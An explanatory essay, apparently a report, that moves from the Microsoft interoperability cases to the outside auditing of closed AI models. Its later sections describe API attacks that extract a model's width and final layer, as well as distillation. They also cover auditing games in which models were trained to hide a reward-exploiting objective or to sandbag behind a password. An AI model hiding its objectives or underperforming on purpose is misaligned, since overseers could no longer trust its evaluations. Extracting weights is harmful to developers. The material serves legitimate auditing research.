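The hearing was part of a case that began in September 1998, when Sun Microsystems, which made rival servers, asked Microsoft for the information Sun's software needed to work with Active Directory. Microsoft refused, and Sun complained to the Commission that December (Tridgell, 2007, *Freeing up the Windows workgroup protocols*).

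In March 2004, the European Commission fined Microsoft €497.2 million for withholding interface information from rivals and for bundling Windows Media Player with Windows. According to the Commission's *Commission concludes on Microsoft investigation, imposes conduct remedies and a fine* (2004), Windows ran on more than 95% of the world's personal computers, and Microsoft had used that near monopoly to gain a dominant position in servers for office workgroups by withholding the information. The Commission gave Microsoft 120 days to supply rivals with "complete and accurate" interface documentation, which it would have to update with each new version of the relevant products. Microsoft could charge a reasonable price for information protected by intellectual property law. It did not have to release its source code, because the Commission thought rivals could build compatible servers without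 it.

Microsoft appealed and asked the court to suspend the order during the appeal. The court's president refused in December 2004, and Microsoft began delivering documents, eventually thousands of pages. The Commission needed someone who could judge their quality. In October 2005 it appointed Neil Barrett, a computer scientist, as monitoring trustee (European Commission, 2005).

Under the 2004 decision, Barrett, the trustee, had access to Microsoft's documents, premises, employees and source code, which is the kind of access an AI auditor might want. But the Commission had to choose the trustee from a list of candidates that Microsoft had drawn up, and Microsoft paid all the costs. According to Out-Law, a legal news service, the trustee also could not make public statements about his functions, and most of his communications with the Commission were internal documents that outsiders could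 not normally obtain. Microsoft's influence over the shortlist does not seem to have made Barrett lenient. Several times, Microsoft announced that it was complying and the Commission, relying on his evaluation, disagreed.

In November 2005 the Commission warned Microsoft of penalties of up to €2 million a day from 15 December. Microsoft submitted revised documents at the end of that month, but Barrett reported that "nothing substantial was added to the technical documentation", according to Agence Europe's *Commission says Microsoft technical documentation still not sufficient* (2006). Microsoft also offered to license the Windows Server source code that implemented the protocols. eWeek described the response from the Commission, competitors and trade groups as lukewarm at best. Out-Law reported that Microsoft accused the Commission and Barrett of "actively and secretly working with Microsoft's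 adversaries".

On 12 July 2006 the Commission imposed a €280.5 million penalty on Microsoft because its documentation was still incomplete and inaccurate. Out-Law calculates this as €1.5 million a day for 187 days. The European Commission's *Commission imposes penalty payment of €280.5 million on Microsoft for continued non-compliance* (2006) explains that the Commission set aside only €500,000 of the possible €2 million a day for unreasonable terms, because rivals could not build compatible servers at any price without usable documents. The Commission also raised the maximum daily penalty to €3 million from the end of July.

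Microsoft had meanwhile settled with Sun, Novell and other companies that had supplied the Commission with evidence, at a total cost of about $3.6 billion. Sun and Novell could no longer help defend the decision on appeal, and neither could Allison, who worked for Novell. Tridgell and Volker Lendecke instead gave the Commission technical support through the Free Software Foundation Europe. The Commission could still use the evidence the companies had already provided, and Tridgell says it was able to conduct the appeal without them because its investigation had been thorough.

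### The 2007 judgment and the royalties

The Court of First Instance (2007) upheld the main decision in September 2007. A dominant company can normally choose its business partners, but its refusal to license intellectual property can still be an abuse if competitors cannot operate in a neighbouring market without it, the refusal would exclude effective competition there, and the refusal would prevent a new product that customers may want. Even then, the company can defend itself by showing an objective justification. The court held that Microsoft's refusal met these conditions and had no such justification. It also rejected Microsoft's claim that the Commission really wanted to let rivals clone Windows.

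Microsoft won on one point, as the court annulled the trustee's independent powers and the requirement that Microsoft pay for him. The Commission could hire an expert to advise it, but it could not give an outsider its own powers of investigation. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 4.3.2009 on the deletion of Article 7* (2009) records that the Commission repaid Microsoft's costs, funded the trustee itself from the date of the judgment and then abolished the post, relying instead on experts it could hire when necessary. The court objected that no European law allowed the Commission to create such a post, and did not question the quality of Barrett's work. A regulator that wants an outside expert to have standing access to a company's staff and code therefore needs either a statute or the company's consent.

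The remaining dispute was about price. Microsoft first asked for 2.98% of a rival product's revenue for the interface information and 3.87% for a patent licence. In May 2007 it reduced these rates to 0.5% and 0.7% for sales in Europe. On 22 October, five weeks after the judgment, it began offering the information for a flat fee of €10,000, with an optional patent licence at 0.4%. ECER's *Commission legt Microsoft boete van 899 miljoen euro op* (2008), a Dutch page that reproduces the Commission's announcement, lists the rates. In February 2008 the Commission imposed a further penalty of €899 million on Microsoft for charging unreasonable prices for the information from 21 June 2006 to 21 October 2007.

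To decide what Microsoft could reasonably charge, the Commission separated the value of the technology from the value of being able to work with Windows. Rivals would pay a lot for even a trivial detail if their servers failed without it, but that price would reflect Microsoft's dominance more than its inventiveness. The Commission found that 166 of 173 technologies were not innovative. In June 2012 the General Court (formerly the Court of First Instance) accepted this assessment, according to SCL's *Microsoft v EU Commission* (2012). The court reduced the penalty to €860 million because the Commission had told Microsoft in a 2005 letter that it could restrict the distribution of open-source products until the 2007 judgment. The fine and the two later penalties then came to about €1.64 billion.

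### What Samba agreed to

Microsoft's draft licence of October 2007 dismayed Samba's developers. Barrett noticed a discussion of it on Groklaw, a website about technology law, and put Tridgell in touch with the head of Microsoft's protocol licensing team. They made about 50 changes over eight drafts. On 20 December the Protocol Freedom Information Foundation (PFIF), a non-profit organisation that lawyers had created for the purpose, signed the agreement. Tridgell (2007) went through its terms in *The PFIF Agreement*.

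The foundation paid a single fee of €10,000, and no developer or user owed royalties. Individual developers could then become its subcontractors and read the documents, provided they kept them confidential. This obligation ended three months after a developer gave up access, which mattered to programmers who might want to change jobs. The agreement was to last five years, but developers could keep the documents they had when it ended.

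Samba's developers could also publish the source code they wrote using the documents, under the free-software licence that Samba already used. This included the detailed code comments and change notes they had always written. Code that follows a protocol naturally resembles a description of it, so Microsoft agreed not to treat such similarities as copyright infringement. The confidentiality terms did not cover what the developers already knew. To ensure this, Tridgell had asked Microsoft to restrict information "obtained from" its documents instead of information "contained in" them. The latter wording might have taken away the team's right to distribute its own earlier papers.

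The agreement included no patent licence. Microsoft instead listed the patents it considered relevant and promised not to enforce any others against anyone who developed or distributed software based on the documents. It could add new patents to the list only after giving plenty of warning. Samba's developers still had to avoid infringing the listed patents, but they had a limited number to check. FFII's *EU tells open source to start paying MS patent tax* (2007), a press release from a group that campaigns against software patents, had attacked the Commission for accepting the 0.4% patent royalty. Free-software projects cannot pay a royalty on each copy because anyone may copy their programs.

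Samba (2007) announced that Microsoft would also have to keep the documents current and help correct errors. Practical Technology reported that Microsoft had 15 days to update them when it changed a protocol. At Tridgell's request, Microsoft would also run a mailing list where licensees could discuss the protocols with each other. Auditors who sign confidentiality agreements could use several of these terms, especially the explicit right to publish their own work and to keep using what they knew before they signed.

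By May 2008 Microsoft had made its protocol documentation public, which the European decision had not required. Linux Today's *Andrew Bartlett on Samba, Microsoft, and Active Directory* quotes Bartlett as saying that nobody in the free-software community had expected the release.

### The American programme and its Technical Committee

The United States had also sued Microsoft in 1998, and a federal judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, approved a settlement in November 2002. It required Microsoft to license the protocols that Windows PCs use to communicate with its servers, which Microsoft did through the Microsoft Communications Protocol Program (MCPP). Licensees paid a royalty on each copy they sold, and the programme made no provision for free software, so Samba could not use it. Tridgell thought the programme had set the industry back, because companies that signed its confidentiality terms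 stopped sharing what they knew at the engineering events where they used to test their products together.

The settlement also created a Technical Committee of three software experts. They had offices at Microsoft, which paid for their work, and they could read its source code and interview its staff. In return, they could not comment publicly on their work, and the government could not use their findings as evidence in court. Microsoft had agreed to the committee, so the committee's powers did not have the legal weakness that ended the European trustee's.

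The committee tested the documents by having its engineers try to build prototype servers from them, while Microsoft answered their questions and corrected the text. Nobody intended to sell or distribute the prototypes, and the engineers would stop once they could conclude that a given part of the documentation was complete and accurate. This directly tests whether an outsider can build from a specification, and is much more demanding than reading it for mistakes.

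The documents did badly, and in 2006 Microsoft agreed to rewrite them and to extend the licensing part of the settlement by two years, to November 2009. In January 2008 Kollar-Kotelly extended most of the other terms to the same date because of the delay. InternetNews' *DoJ Says Microsoft Cooperating but Slow* (2008) reported that Microsoft was still delivering documents slowly and had removed some protocols from them without notice. At a hearing in September 2008, a lawyer for Microsoft denied that the company had been lackadaisical. According to a news report quoted by Techrights (2008), a website hostile to Microsoft, Kollar-Kotelly found it interesting that the committee was bringing Microsoft along "and not the other way around". In 2009 the parties agreed on another 18-month extension, and the settlement expired in May 2011.

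### Why did Microsoft need years to describe its own protocols?

Microsoft's *Statement on July 12 Fine Announced by European Commission* (2006), issued by its general counsel, Brad Smith, said that the Commission had clearly defined the requirements for the documentation only in April 2006, and that Microsoft had met nearly all of them in the three months since. More than 300 employees were working on the final delivery. Smith added that over a dozen companies were already selling products based on similar documentation from the American programme. The Commission replied that the obligation had been specific from the start and had not changed.

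Microsoft's critics thought it was stalling, and it had a reason to, since every month of delay protected its share of the server market. Techrights refused to believe that outside experts could understand Microsoft's protocols better than Microsoft did. Bartlett praised the engineers who answered his questions but complained that Microsoft had written the documents "so as to frustrate the implementer at every turn". Both remarks ended up in evidence in the American case.

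Bartlett's experience also points to a less sinister reason. Many of the documents came from what he called an "archaeological" process, in which programmers worked out a protocol's rules from the code because its designers had left the company without describing it. Source code determines what a program does, but it does not show which behaviour other programs rely on and which is accidental. When Windows NT released a lock only some of the time, a complete description of the code would have included the bug, but a useful specification would have had to set out the intended behaviour. Microsoft's offer of source code was a poor substitute for documents because a rival would have had to do the same archaeology, and its engineers would have read the code they most needed to avoid copying.

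Both explanations are probably right, at different times. Microsoft's sudden progress in 2006 came after the Commission had both clarified its requirements and threatened daily penalties, so it does not show which made the difference. The American record is better evidence that the work was hard. The committee's engineers were still finding faults long after Microsoft had agreed to start again, when the company had little left to gain from delay and a judge was watching. But difficulty does not explain everything. Bartlett needed more than six months to get a correct text file of the Active Directory schema, which defines what kinds of record the system can hold. Windows imports such a file during installation, and he could not see why Microsoft didn't send him a copy, though he accepted that Microsoft had not caused all of the delay.

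The documents were useful despite their flaws. Samba had three separate pieces of code for reading the message that locates a domain controller. Bartlett learned from the documents how the formats were related and replaced all three with one. The documents also described Microsoft's variation on the standard method of synchronising clocks, which put some bits in the opposite order. Without that description, the developers would have had to do more guessing about encryption. Microsoft also invited the Samba team to its headquarters for a week in 2008, where its testers found many bugs in Samba and some of the original developers spent whole days tracking down the harder ones.

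Bartlett concluded that the team was more productive, but that using the documents without tests would be foolish because they were sometimes wrong. Samba had such tests because its developers had spent years probing Windows from outside. He also noted that the documents had not attracted many new developers. The Commission was more positive in a 2012 statement, reproduced by MediaLaws, which credited its enforcement with bringing "a range of innovative products" to market. Lendecke said in April 2026 that Microsoft had documented its protocols very well for many years, "until the cloud happened". As companies move the management of user accounts to Microsoft's own computers, fewer of the relevant messages pass between machines that outsiders can own and test.

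### Apple and the Digital Markets Act

The European Union has since put a similar duty into legislation with the Digital Markets Act (DMA), adopted in 2022, which applies to a few very large technology companies that the Commission designates as gatekeepers. Among other things, it requires Apple to let other companies' devices and services work with the iPhone features that Apple's own products use, free of charge. The Commission does not have to prove an abuse first. In September 2024 it opened proceedings to specify Apple's duties, and it issued two orders on 19 March 2025, about six months later, whereas Sun had waited more than five years for a decision on its complaint.

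One order covers nine features that connect an iPhone to other devices. They include showing the phone's notifications on a watch, pairing a new accessory by holding it nearby, and switching headphones automatically between devices. Apple already offered these to owners of its own watches and headphones. The other order covers how developers request access to further features. Apple has to give them more technical documentation, keep them informed, and decide on their requests according to a predictable timetable. Microsoft had also promised to help correct errors in its documents, but Bartlett waited more than six months for a correct copy of one file.

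Apple's main objection is that the orders endanger its customers' security and privacy. In a December 2024 paper, it singled out Meta, which had made more requests for access than any other company, and warned that granting them all could let Meta read people's messages and see which apps they use. Apple has also complained about having to give its inventions to competitors for free. Its privacy argument is more substantial than anything Microsoft offered in defence of its server protocols, because a notification may contain a private message from someone who has never dealt with the company that made the watch. But the watch's owner has chosen to use it, European data protection law applies to its maker, and the DMA lets Apple take necessary and proportionate measures to protect the integrity of the phone's operating system.

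Apple asked the General Court in May 2025 to annul the orders. A legal challenge does not automatically suspend an order, as Microsoft had found in 2004, so Apple had to start complying with a timetable that runs through 2026. In one dispute with the Commission, Apple objected to giving other manufacturers the list of Wi-Fi networks that an iPhone shares with an Apple Watch. In late 2025 it chose to stop sharing the list automatically with its own watches in the EU.

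## Querying closed models from outside

Samba's developers worked out most of Windows' rules by sending requests to a server and studying the replies. Outsiders can study a closed AI model in much the same way through its API. But Samba's developers owned the servers they tested, whereas a closed model runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can alter the API, update the model or close a researcher's account at any time.

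The replies are also harder to compare. Samba's developers could send the same requests to two servers and investigate any difference. A language model usually picks each word at random, weighted by the probabilities it calculates, so it may answer the same prompt differently each time. Testers have to collect many replies and compare them statistically.

### Measuring a model's width

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) showed that an API can reveal precise facts about the inside of a closed model. The method relies on how a model chooses its next token (a word or piece of a word). The model condenses the preceding text into a list of numbers called the hidden state, whose length is the model's width. It then multiplies the hidden state by a table of weights, the final layer, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the scores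 into probabilities.

The vocabulary is much larger than the width, so the scores can't all vary independently. One version of Meta's LLaMA, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096.

A toy model with five words and a width of two shows why this matters. Its hidden state is a pair of numbers, *a* and *b*. Its final layer gives "cat" the score *a*, "dog" *b*, "fish" *a* + *b*, "bird" *a* − *b* and "frog" *a* + 2*b*. Three prompts might produce these scores:

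| Prompt | Hidden state | cat | dog | fish | bird | frog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Second | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 5 |
| Third | (2, −1) | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

An outsider who sees only the scores can notice that the third row equals the first minus the second. Any further prompt will also produce some combination of the first two rows, because the model has only two hidden numbers to vary. If each row is a point in five-dimensional space, all the points lie in a two-dimensional plane, so the model's width is two.

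The columns reveal the final layer. The score for "fish" is always the sum of the scores for "cat" and "dog", and similar rules give the scores for "bird" and "frog". But the outsider cannot recover the hidden numbers, because a model that doubled *a* and *b* and halved its final-layer weights would produce exactly the same scores.

In general, the scores are *z* = *Wh*, where *h* is a hidden state of width *d* and *W* is the final layer. Placing the scores from many prompts side by side gives a matrix *Q* = *WH*. Its rank (the largest number of columns with none a combination of the others) cannot exceed *d*, and reaches *d* with enough varied prompts. In practice, rounding errors blur the count, so researchers use singular value decomposition, which measures how much the data vary in each independent direction. The variation drops sharply after about *d* directions. On an open model with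 a width of 2,048, Carlini and colleagues found the drop at 2,047. The same calculation recovers *W* multiplied by an unknown *d*-by-*d* matrix, which corresponds to the doubling and halving in the toy model.

No commercial API returned the full list of scores. Some did show the probabilities of the likeliest tokens and let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, for instance to block an unwanted word. Together these two features disclosed enough to calculate the rest. With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tested five of its models:

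| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five widths but asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. At about the same time, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) used the same property in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* to estimate the width of another version of GPT-3.5. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of probabilities and found the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, since developers usually choose powers of two and faulty replies would inflate the count. Unlike the widths OpenAI confirmed, their estimate depends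 partly on this convention.

The final layer is a small part of a model, holding about 131 million of roughly 7 billion weights, or 2%, in the LLaMA version mentioned above. Carlini and colleagues wrote in a blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), that their attack probably could not be extended to the whole model, because the earlier layers contain steps that are not simple multiplication. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) examined the next layer down in a toy model and found that 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one table could change without affecting any reply, because the inputs never exercised them. No method could recover those weights from those replies. Although the toy model was very small, an auditor has a similar problem with a real model's behaviour on prompts nobody has tried.

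### How companies closed the gap

Carlini and colleagues notified the companies in December 2023. Google changed its API after the customary 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited queries that combined probabilities with adjusted scores, which made the attack much more expensive but not impossible. The attack did not work on Anthropic's API, which had never let users adjust scores. Ellis, Wang and colleagues report in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) that by July 2026 most commercial providers had removed score adjustment and showed only the probability of the token the model had picked.

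Microsoft changed its protocols while Samba's developers were studying them, but the changes came in a new version of Windows, so the developers could keep testing the servers they already had. API users have no copy of the old model, so a change to the model can end a line of research for everyone at once.

The AI companies had a better reason than Microsoft, because researchers had shown them a way to steal weights and had suggested these restrictions among the remedies. But the restrictions also removed a tool for checking on the companies. Finlayson and colleagues had urged providers to treat the leak as a feature, since it let customers detect changes to a model but would not let a competitor rebuild it.

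Ellis and colleagues have since recovered some of the lost information less directly. They estimate a model's width from the single probability that APIs still reveal, then use its reply time to estimate its number of layers and total size. They tested 32 open models with up to 30 billion weights. On average, their width estimates were off by 23% and, for models with more than three billion weights, their estimates of layers and total size were off by about 53%. Finding the width cost 12 to 190 times as much as Carlini's method. A typical attack used about 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 at one dollar per million.

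Other methods use only the text of a model's replies. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, calculates a minimum size for a closed model from how well it continues passages of well-known texts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses obscure facts that a model must memorise because it can't deduce them. Both methods are harder to block than Carlini's, since a company can't easily stop its model from answering questions. But an auditor can't tell from a model's size whether it is dangerous. These measurements are more useful for answering narrower questions, such as whether a company has replaced a large model with a smaller one.

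### Checking which model an API serves

An audit of one model is worth little if customers receive another. Many companies sell access to open models such as Llama, and they can save money by storing the weights less precisely (quantization), which may make the model less capable. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for such changes. The tester sends a set of about 25 prompts to the API and to a reference copy of the model, and collects around ten replies per prompt from each. A program measures how similar two replies to the same prompt are by counting the positions at which they contain the same token. It then calculates:

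difference = (average similarity within the API's replies) + (average similarity within the reference replies) − 2 × (average similarity between the two groups)

If both groups of replies came from the same model, the result should be close to zero. To estimate how large a difference could arise by chance, the program can shuffle the replies between the groups many times and repeat the calculation each time.

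The test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting quantization or a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text), with a false-alarm rate of 5%. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 versions of four Llama models offered by nine companies. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released, some by more than an entirely different model would have. Each test cost less than $1. The test doesn't show why a version differs, and a software error could have the same effect as deliberate cost-cutting. It can also miss changes. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites later work by Cai and colleagues in which text-based tests failed to detect quantization about half the time.

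A closed model is harder to check because outsiders have no reference copy. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 security studies, points out that a tester can then only compare the API's replies with its earlier ones. Another option is to look for patterns typical of a known model. Zhou and colleagues describe LLMmap, a tool that identified 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy after eight exchanges. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) uses the number of tokens an API reports for each prompt, but acknowledges that a dishonest company could change the numbers.

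Model substitution has already affected research. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) investigated "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often to people in countries where the developers don't offer it. They found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 academic papers. They tested 24 models sold by three of the services, and 11 failed an identity check. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% on a set of medical questions through the official API and about 37% through the shadow APIs. In safety tests, some models appeared less harmful than the official version and others nearly twice as harmful. A researcher who can't get official access may therefore publish a safety finding about the wrong model.

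A developer could offer stronger proof. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, observe that the scores lie on a curved surface within the flat space that Carlini's method finds, and that each model has its own surface. If a developer gave a trusted auditor the details of that surface, the auditor could check whether a set of probabilities came from the model without holding all its weights. The check requires an API that returns probabilities, and few now do. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026), in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, propose returning only the order in which the model ranks tokens. They prove that constructing another final layer that allows the same rankings is computationally very hard, and a short enough list doesn't leak the weights. But the list would still be long, since they needed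 the top 2,481 tokens to tell one 8-billion-weight model from its further-trained version.

Zhou and colleagues also review proofs that use cryptography or special hardware, and found none that customers could adopt without the provider's help.

### Silent updates

Developers also change their models by training them further, rewriting the hidden instructions that precede each conversation, or adjusting the software that runs them. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked two versions of GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. The March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. GPT-4 had mostly switched from guessing "prime" to guessing "not prime", so the result did not show that it had become worse at mathematics. But anyone who relied on the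 March result in June would still have been misled.

An auditor can use Gao and colleagues' test to detect such changes by saving replies from the original audit and comparing them with new ones. In their experiments, the test usually detected further training on as few as 1,000 examples. Training on computer code even changed how the model continued Wikipedia articles. Finlayson and colleagues' 2024 method could also help an auditor identify the kind of change. If the scores changed but stayed in the same flat space, the developer had probably altered the hidden instructions or retrained only part of the model. If the space itself changed, the developer had probably retrained the whole model. Auditors largely lost this method when companies restricted their APIs.

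These comparisons don't show whether an update made a model safer or more dangerous, so the auditor has to repeat the relevant safety tests. An auditor who compares a few hundred ordinary replies may also miss a change that affects only rare prompts. Some developers let customers request a specific dated version of a model, which helps an auditor repeat a test, but they eventually withdraw old versions.

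### Why a copy is weak evidence

In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a strong model (the teacher), collects its replies and trains a second model (the student) to produce similar ones. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. A rival can also distil a company's model through an API, without learning anything about the model's weights.

Researchers distinguish two aims in copying a model: accuracy, where the copy performs as well as the original on ordinary tasks, and fidelity, where it gives the same answers. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) extends fidelity to inputs designed to cause mistakes. A rival needs only accuracy, and perhaps only for one profitable skill. *JudgeStealer* (2026) describes earlier work that copied just a model's ability to write code. An auditor would need fidelity, especially on the unusual prompts where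 dangerous behaviour may appear.

If a teacher model writes insecure code only when a prompt mentions a certain company, a student model trained on its outputs will probably not learn this behavior unless the training prompts happen to include that company's name. The student may also have faults that the teacher lacks. An auditor who tested only the student could therefore miss a dangerous fault in the teacher or blame the teacher for one it doesn't have.

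Still, a similar model can help an auditor decide what to try. Zhou and colleagues report that researchers found text strings that broke the safeguards of open models, and that these strings also worked on GPT-3.5 in 86.6% of attempts and on GPT-4 in 46.9%. The attacks were evidence about GPT-4 only because the researchers had tested them on it.

How much ability a student gains is less clear. Zhou and colleagues cite a finding by Gudibande and colleagues that imitation mostly taught a student the teacher's style and rarely its knowledge or skill. They conclude that imitation poses a limited threat to the best models. This seems to understate the threat. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek made smaller open models much better at mathematics by training them on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from its R1 model.

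### The accusations of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In talks with the United States in July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models.

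Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) quotes an unnamed American official who considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. These accounts don't establish how much distillation contributed, and both sides have an interest in the answer.

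The dispute also affects researchers who don't intend to build a model. A company cannot recognise distillation from a single query, because each one looks like an ordinary question. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) therefore treats detection as monitoring traffic for patterns across many requests. A safety researcher who sends thousands of systematic prompts may produce similar patterns. Companies have also hidden information that both distillers and safety researchers want. In September 2024, OpenAI cited competitive advantage as one reason for not showing users the raw reasoning text of its o1 model. An auditor could have used that text to find out why the model gave a dangerous answer.

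*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists model theft among the risks of letting auditors work remotely. It recommends technical safeguards and confidentiality agreements so that companies can still give auditors deeper access. These measures would help auditors a company has agreed to admit, but not someone who signs up for an ordinary account.

### Terms of service and account bans

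Ordinary users have to accept the company's terms of service. OpenAI's prohibit them from trying to discover the underlying components of its models, which would seem to cover measuring a model's width. Carlini and colleagues had permission, but other researchers may not get it. As with software, a contract can forbid reverse engineering that copyright law might allow.

A company rarely needs to sue a researcher, because it can close the researcher's account. In *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (2024), Gary Marcus and Reid Southen described how the image generator Midjourney produced near-copies of film frames. Midjourney banned Southen, a film artist, after he began publishing the results.

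Under the DMCA, the American law against bypassing access controls, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. One exemption already covered good-faith research into security flaws. Some researchers asked for another that would let them study generative AI for problems such as bias and harmful outputs.

The Librarian refused the DMCA exemption in October 2024. The Register accepted that the research mattered, but found that the obstacles researchers described, such as suspended accounts, came from the companies' control over their own platforms, so an exemption would not have removed them. This reasoning is persuasive on that point, because a company could have closed Southen's account even with an exemption. The refusal left researchers dependent on the companies' goodwill, though it did not make AI research illegal.

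### Safe harbours

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks companies to make two commitments. (Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave.) The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. The second, a technical safe harbour, is a promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts. To prevent abuse, independent bodies such as universities could approve researchers in advance, or the company could give suspended researchers a fair appeal. More than 100 researchers and other experts signed an open letter in support.

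The technical commitment matters more for everyday research, since a promise not to sue is little use to someone who can no longer reach the model. It is also harder for a company to make, because a distiller could pose as a safety researcher, and a company that never suspended anyone claiming to be one would have trouble stopping misuse. Having an outside body approve researchers is a reasonable answer. It would also keep the company from choosing only friendly researchers, a risk when developers run their own access programmes.

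Several companies already had legal safe harbours for people who reported security flaws, and OpenAI extended its own to academic research on model safety. Anthropic and Meta reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Since August 2024, Anthropic has also paid invited researchers to look for ways around its models' safeguards. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues asked companies to accept reports of all kinds of flaws from anyone, under rules that protect the person reporting.

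In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting programmes for other organisations, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing as authorised, take no legal action over such testing and waive terms of service that would prohibit it. Adoption is voluntary, and the promise covers only systems that the adopting company controls.

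## The hidden-objective audit and other tests of deeper access

A safe harbour protects researchers who query a model from outside, but it does not give them access to the model's internals. It is hard to judge from real audits how much that access would help. Accolade's engineers knew they had succeeded when their game ran on the console, but an auditor who finds nothing can't tell whether the model is sound or the audit was weak. Researchers get around this by planting a fault in a model and asking others to find it without telling them what it is, an exercise they call an auditing game.

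### The hidden-objective audit

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes the best-known game, which took place at Anthropic. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the language model to earn high scores from it. But the scores are imperfect, and a reward model may, for example, favour answers that agree with the user even when the user is wrong. For the planted fault, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit such biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

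The training had three stages, which Anthropic later repeated on an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, so that anyone could study the result. The first stage used invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models. These were plain text rather than conversations, to imitate how a model learns facts early in training. Black-box attempts to expose the finished model's hidden objective failed.

*Open source replication of the auditing game model organism* recounts that four human teams investigated the original model. Three found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The team that failed had only API access. Goyal and colleagues contrast it with a successful team that had the model's weights and training data.

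This fits the view that auditors need more than an API, but four teams are too few to settle the matter. If one team had failed only through bad luck or lack of skill, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with the API. The successful team in Goyal and colleagues' comparison had both the weights and the training data, so its success doesn't show which of the two mattered. If the original training data resembled the replica's, it included documents about the biases the model had learned to exploit, and a team could have found the objective by searching them. Few developers will have training data that describes a model's flaws so directly. The researchers also tested only one objective, which they had installed on purpose, and auditors who can find it may still miss one that emerges by accident.

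The game also produced a technique that doesn't require access to the weights. In user persona sampling, the auditor gives the model the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it write what the user would say. Training may have taught the model to hide its objective when it writes as the assistant, but it might still reveal that objective when it writes as the user.

### Auditors against sandbagging

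Companies test models for dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards they need. A model that sandbags, or hides how capable it is, could therefore be released with too few safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging. Unlike the study by Marks and colleagues, it also included models that were not sandbagging, so auditors could make false accusations.

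A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the researchers confirm that the models still had the ability. The other three weren't hiding any ability, but the red team could give them harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors. The auditors, a blue team of similar size, then had to identify the sandbagging models.

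In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three sound models as sandbaggers. Random guessing would probably have done better. The red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model's actual answers, so their mistakes looked natural. The blue team did better with probes, which are small programs trained to recognise a pattern in a model's internal activity. A probe for deception correctly picked out one sandbagger on many of the tests, but the planted oddities also triggered it, and the team didn't know which results to trust.

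In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on a few correct answers. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbaggers' full performance. It sometimes also improved the sound models, and the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. These errors may not matter much to an auditor who mainly needs to know how dangerous a model could be, since the auditor can train the model before measuring it. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this for now.

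Their evidence comes from one blue team and ten models, five of which were simpler models from a practice game where black-box methods mostly worked. They also warn that a model that underperforms until given a password may be easier to restore to full performance than one that underperforms for its own reasons.

### AI investigators and 56 planted behaviours

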